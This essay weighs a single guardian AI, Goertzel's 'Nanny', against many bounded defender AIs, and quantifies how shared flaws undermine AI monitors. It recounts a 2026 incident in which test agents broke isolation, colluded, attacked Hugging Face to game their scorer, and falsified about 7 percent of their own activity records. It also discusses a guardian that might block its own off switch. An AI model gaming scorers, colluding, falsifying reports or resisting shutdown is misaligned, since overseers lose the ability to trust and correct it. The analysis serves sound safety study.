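Both remedies for a vulnerable world need more attention than people can supply. The Panopticon would produce billions of video feeds, and software maintainers already can't keep up with reports of flaws. AI could do much of this work. One option is a single guardian AI with the authority and means to prevent catastrophes worldwide. The other is many AI systems with different owners, each protecting something, so that nobody controls them all.

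### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) described such a guardian in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* He thinks that nobody can stop technological progress, that it lets people do more and more damage with less money and skill, and that governments are too slow to keep up. The ideal protector would be a vastly superhuman AI that kept its human-friendly values as it improved itself, but nobody knows how to build one. Goertzel therefore proposed a mildly superhuman AI that would keep people safe while they worked out how to build the ideal one. A later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a version that would hold back vastly superhuman AI forever.

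"Mildly" is relative, because the Nanny might exceed human intelligence about as far as humans exceed apes. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and control a huge number of robots, along with factories, buildings and self-driving cars. It would try to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and it would block any technology that threatened its ability to do its job. Goertzel would limit it in four ways:

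- It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals or quickly raising its own intelligence.
- It would avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
- It would stay open to the suggestion that it was misinterpreting its goals.
- It would hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel chose the name Nanny because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then goes away. He calls the 200-year figure arbitrary and doesn't say what should happen afterward, since people would use the time to work that out. But control would pass to another AI rather than back to people, and after relying on the Nanny for generations, people would have to judge whether its successor was safe.

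The risk also depends on how long the Nanny rules. If it had a 0.1 percent chance each year of going irreversibly wrong, the total chance would be about 5 percent over 50 years and 18 percent over 200. Even the 200-year risk could be worth taking, because a world without the Nanny that faced a 0.5 percent yearly chance of devastation would have about a 63 percent chance of suffering it in that time.

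### What a guardian would take over

A guardian this powerful would create a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A singleton could contain many independent groups with different goals, and a machine might enforce a few background rules so discreetly that people hardly noticed it. Bostrom thought a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually.

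The table compares how one guardian AI would carry out preventive policing and global governance with how several separate defending AIs would deal with the same problems.

| Task | In Bostrom's plan | With a guardian AI | With many defending AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing an attack | Software classifies everyone's activity | The guardian watches everyone | Each owner's AI watches its own network, laboratory or building |
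| Judging an alarm | Officers review the recording | The guardian decides | The owner decides, perhaps with a second AI |
| Stopping the attacker | Police or drones intervene | Robots intervene | Hardened targets withstand the attack |
| Dealing with states that refuse | An institution or superpower compels them | The guardian compels them | Other countries defend themselves |
| Preventing arms races | Inspectors enforce a ban | The guardian blocks the weapons | Each state protects its own forces |

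A guardian AI could look for a black-ball weapon without explaining it to anyone. This would be a clear advantage over the Panopticon's human officers, who might misuse what they learned about the weapon. But the same secrecy would prevent people from checking whether an arrest was justified.

Goertzel accepts that installing the guardian would still take either much closer cooperation between powerful governments or one party acting without anyone's permission. These are essentially the two routes to global governance that Bostrom describes. A guardian could therefore enforce an existing agreement, but it wouldn't make an agreement easier to reach. If one country tried to install it alone, its rivals would have a reason to attack before it was ready.

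### Whether a safe Nanny is easier to build

According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, the AI safety researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making a Nanny AI safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a vastly superhuman AI safe. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *LINK*, a 2011 post by Althaus, thought a Nanny AI might be an even harder problem, because its designers would also have to give it a specific job.

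Goertzel finds this implausible. An AI that keeps rewriting itself has to preserve its goals through every change, and its designers can't foresee what it will become, whereas the Nanny would mostly stay as its designers built it. He also rejects the worry that power would corrupt the Nanny, since the saying "power corrupts" describes human psychology. He says the argument that AI systems will naturally seek power applies to systems competing with equals, and the Nanny would have no equals.

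Goertzel's reply answers the worry about self-improvement better than the worry about goals. The Nanny would still need correct goals from the start, and if they were wrong, its inhibition against changing them would preserve the mistake. As a safeguard, he would make the Nanny open to criticism, but he concedes that it could misinterpret that instruction too. He also suggests getting a feel for how it behaves before giving it much power, which would catch some mistakes but perhaps not those that appear only afterward.

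### Many bounded defenders

Goertzel says he hates bosses and bureaucracies, and he went on to lead SingularityNET, which aims to create benevolent and decentralized AI, according to Big Think's *Ben Goertzel*. Buterin has a similar dislike but rejects the single guardian. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that putting all the power into one organization would create a Big Brother "from which there is no escape". He would rather give many people and institutions AI tools for resisting hacking and manipulation.

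The engineer Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes organizing such tools as a growing collection of services that each do a bounded task, whereas people had usually imagined superintelligence as one mind pursuing its own goals. One service might design a vaccine, a second predict its side effects, and a third look for mistakes in both results, without any of them having authority over a laboratory. Drexler sees agents as one kind of product and not "a natural or necessary engine of progress" (quoted in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*). He thinks people can prevent collusion by using systems with different training and knowledge and by limiting communication between them.

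In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that his model fit the AI of the time quite well, although the technology had developed in ways he hadn't expected. Since then, companies have built agents that work for long periods with little supervision. Bounded services are still possible, but developers have to choose them over agents that can do more.

### Ten monitors and one shared flaw

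Suppose that ten AI monitors check for threats, that each misses 10 percent of them, and that an alarm from any one monitor is enough to stop a threat. If their mistakes are independent, all ten miss the same threat only 0.1^10 of the time, or once in ten billion. Now suppose that 1 percent of threats exploit a flaw that all ten share. With a shared fraction s, an individual miss rate m and n monitors, the joint miss rate is

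s + (1 − s) × mⁿ

| Monitors | All miss, if independent | All miss, if 1 percent of threats exploit a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 10.9 percent |
| 2 | 1 percent | 2.0 percent |
| 3 | 0.1 percent | 1.1 percent |
| 5 | 0.001 percent | 1.0 percent |
| 10 | One in ten billion | 1.0 percent |

Because of the shared flaw, adding monitors after the third achieves almost nothing. Five independent monitors would meet the earlier standard of one failure in 78,000 for stopping all 8,200 plotters, but with the shared flaw about 82 plotters would get through however many monitors there were. Attackers would also look for the flaw, and once somebody found it, a larger share of threats would exploit it.

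Independence would also reduce false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flagged one harmless act in a thousand, ten of them would together flag about 1 percent. Requiring alarms from at least three would cut the rate to about one harmless act in eight million, and the system would still miss only about one threat in 2.7 million. Most of this benefit disappears if the monitors make the same mistakes.

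### How alike the mistakes of AI systems are

Evidence suggests that AI models from different companies often make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared 568 forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical patterns. For human forecasters it is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training barely changed the result.

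Averaging the forecasts of n equally good forecasters whose errors have correlation r is as accurate as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. Ten AI models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are therefore as accurate as about 1.3 independent forecasters, while ten people, whose errors are less correlated, are as accurate as between about 2.7 and 5.3. If two monitors each missed 10 percent of threats and their errors also had a correlation of 0.77, about 8 percent of threats would get past both, compared with 1 percent if their errors were independent.

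Two other papers found that better models are more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The overlap was larger for more accurate models and for models with the same developer or underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone and also found that similarity rose with capability. It warns that people will rely more on AI oversight as models' mistakes get harder to spot, while the AI overseers become more likely to make the same mistakes.

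These results come from forecasts and test questions rather than attacks, so the correlation could be quite different for monitors. They still suggest that the most accurate monitor isn't always the best one to add. Suppose one monitor misses 5 percent of threats. If a second monitor also misses 5 percent, and the correlation between their misses is 0.77, about 3.9 percent of threats get past both. If the second misses 15 percent but the correlation is 0.2, about 2.3 percent get past both. People, physical sensors and air filters may be valuable because they fail for different reasons than language models do.

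### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI accidentally showed how hard it can be to keep AI systems separate. It was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, and each was supposed to work in isolation. METR, a research group that evaluates AI, investigated with Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

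Nobody had told the agents to attack the company. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they tried to trick the automated system that scored their work. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that gave the group useful information. One agent became a coordinator, and METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

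The incident is strong evidence against assuming that isolation will hold. The agents started without a common plan but cooperated once they had similar problems and a way to communicate. The incident is weaker evidence that defenders from rival companies would collude. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that one internal OpenAI model was the main model involved and that another, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. Most of the agents were therefore probably copies of the same model, and none had the job of catching the others.

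The agents also interfered with evidence that a monitor might use. In about 7 percent of the records METR evaluated, an agent had falsified part of its account of what it did, although every case METR saw was small. A monitor that only reads an agent's own account of its work could miss this, so it would need records that the agent cannot change.

The investigation itself relied on AI monitors. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long records, so they gave much of the reading to AI systems that METR calls "often-unreliable". A footnote quoted in a LessWrong discussion, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, describes one example. An AI reviewer failed to say clearly that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively, and a second AI reviewer, asked to check, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR had no specific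 evidence that either did this on purpose. Much of the analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind some of the agents, so this may be a small example of a monitor and its target sharing a flaw.

The same readers criticized OpenAI for setting the investigation's scope and having the right to remove information. METR said OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those the report mentions. But OpenAI's safeguards were outside the investigation's scope, so METR's findings can't show how often monitors missed the agents' activity or why.

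Large numbers of agents can also help defenders. The LessWrong readers point out that one agent recognized the activity as malicious and stayed out. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting the plan to a person, the chance that none reported it would be about six in a million. But copies of one model might all fail to report, so training agents to report misconduct would work better if several developers did it in different ways.

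### How each arrangement fails

A guardian AI can fail in two main ways. Its goals may be wrong from the start, or someone may capture it by controlling its designers, its information or its commands. Either failure would affect everyone at once and, as with a captured world government, would leave no better-run country to copy or escape to.

Many defending AIs fail more often than a single guardian, but usually not all at once. Suppose the guardian has a 1 percent chance of a disastrous flaw and otherwise works perfectly, while each threat has a 1 percent chance of exploiting a flaw the defenders share. Over 100 threats, the defenders have a 63 percent chance of failing at least once. If each threat could destroy a city, losing one city on average would probably be better than a 1 percent chance of losing everything. If each could kill billions, the guardian would be safer. The case for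 a guardian is therefore strongest against an easily made pathogen, provided the guardian's designers can make the chance of disaster that low.

Defenders also have to stay roughly equal. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same, but if the growth rate rises, a small lead widens. Suppose each AI grows in proportion to the square of its capability, and one starts at 1.1 while its rival starts at 1. By the time the rival reaches 10, the leader has reached 110. The leader could then become a guardian that nobody chose, so decentralization can't be a permanent solution unless something limits the lead.

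A race among defenders could also start a conflict. Tools that find weaknesses can serve attackers too, and an automatic counterattack might hit someone innocent. Ten defenders form 45 pairs. If each pair had a 0.1 percent chance per year of a false alarm that led to fighting, the chance of at least one such conflict would be about 4 percent a year. With a hundred defenders, which form 4,950 pairs, it would be over 99 percent. This is a good reason to give defenders Drexler's bounded tasks. An AI that can repair its owner's network but can't attack anyone else's adds protection without adding another possible combatant.

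### Who can switch them off

Goertzel's Nanny would be very hard to switch off. People could suggest that it had misunderstood its goals, but its instructions to block threatening technologies could lead it to block an off switch. Designers could give the switch to a council, and an obedient guardian might accept that. But a council that could reliably overrule the guardian would be the highest authority, and people would need a way to control it. Switching off the guardian would also remove everyone's protection at once, and attackers could wait for that moment.

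With many defenders, each owner can authorize and switch off their own system, and the others keep working if one is shut down. However, thousands of owners may use copies of one company's model. In a statement that METR quotes, OpenAI said that after the July attack it deactivated the main model involved, encrypted it and restricted access to it. It could do so because the model was internal and not open-weight. But a company that can deactivate every owner's copy can also alter every copy.

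### Many defenders and one narrow prohibition

A mixed design would leave most protection to separate defenders and use a global authority to enforce one prohibition, such as a ban on mirror bacteria or on training AI above some level of capability. If the authority could enforce the rule against everyone, it would have part of a singleton's power, but people could still govern themselves differently in everything else.

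Suppose ten of 1,000 dangerous attempts get past all the defenders by exploiting a shared flaw. If the prohibition independently stops 90 percent of those ten, one succeeds on average. But if the authority uses the same AI models to look for violations, the flaw could defeat its checks too, and all ten might succeed. The authority should therefore gather evidence in other ways, such as counting chips, inspecting buildings or testing samples. Even then, one success would be too many if it released a pathogen that kills billions.

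The design works best for prohibitions that can be enforced at a chokepoint, as a limit on training the largest AI systems can be for now. A ban on easy nukes has no chokepoint, so to enforce it the narrow authority would have to monitor everyone, as the Panopticon does.

Its powers would also have to be narrow. An authority that could send robots into any country to enforce one rule could use them to enforce others. One that could only withhold the weekly signatures in Buterin's scheme for AI hardware would be much harder to abuse, but less able to stop a state that removed the chips.

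Bostrom also describes how a singleton could form without a ruler. If enough people or states adopted a common code and favored others who followed it, outsiders could find it in their interest to join. Trade restrictions under the Montreal Protocol worked somewhat like this. The method could get reluctant governments and companies to accept a narrow ban, but it would have little effect on the apocalyptic residual. Hardened targets and controls on ingredients would still be needed to stop those people.
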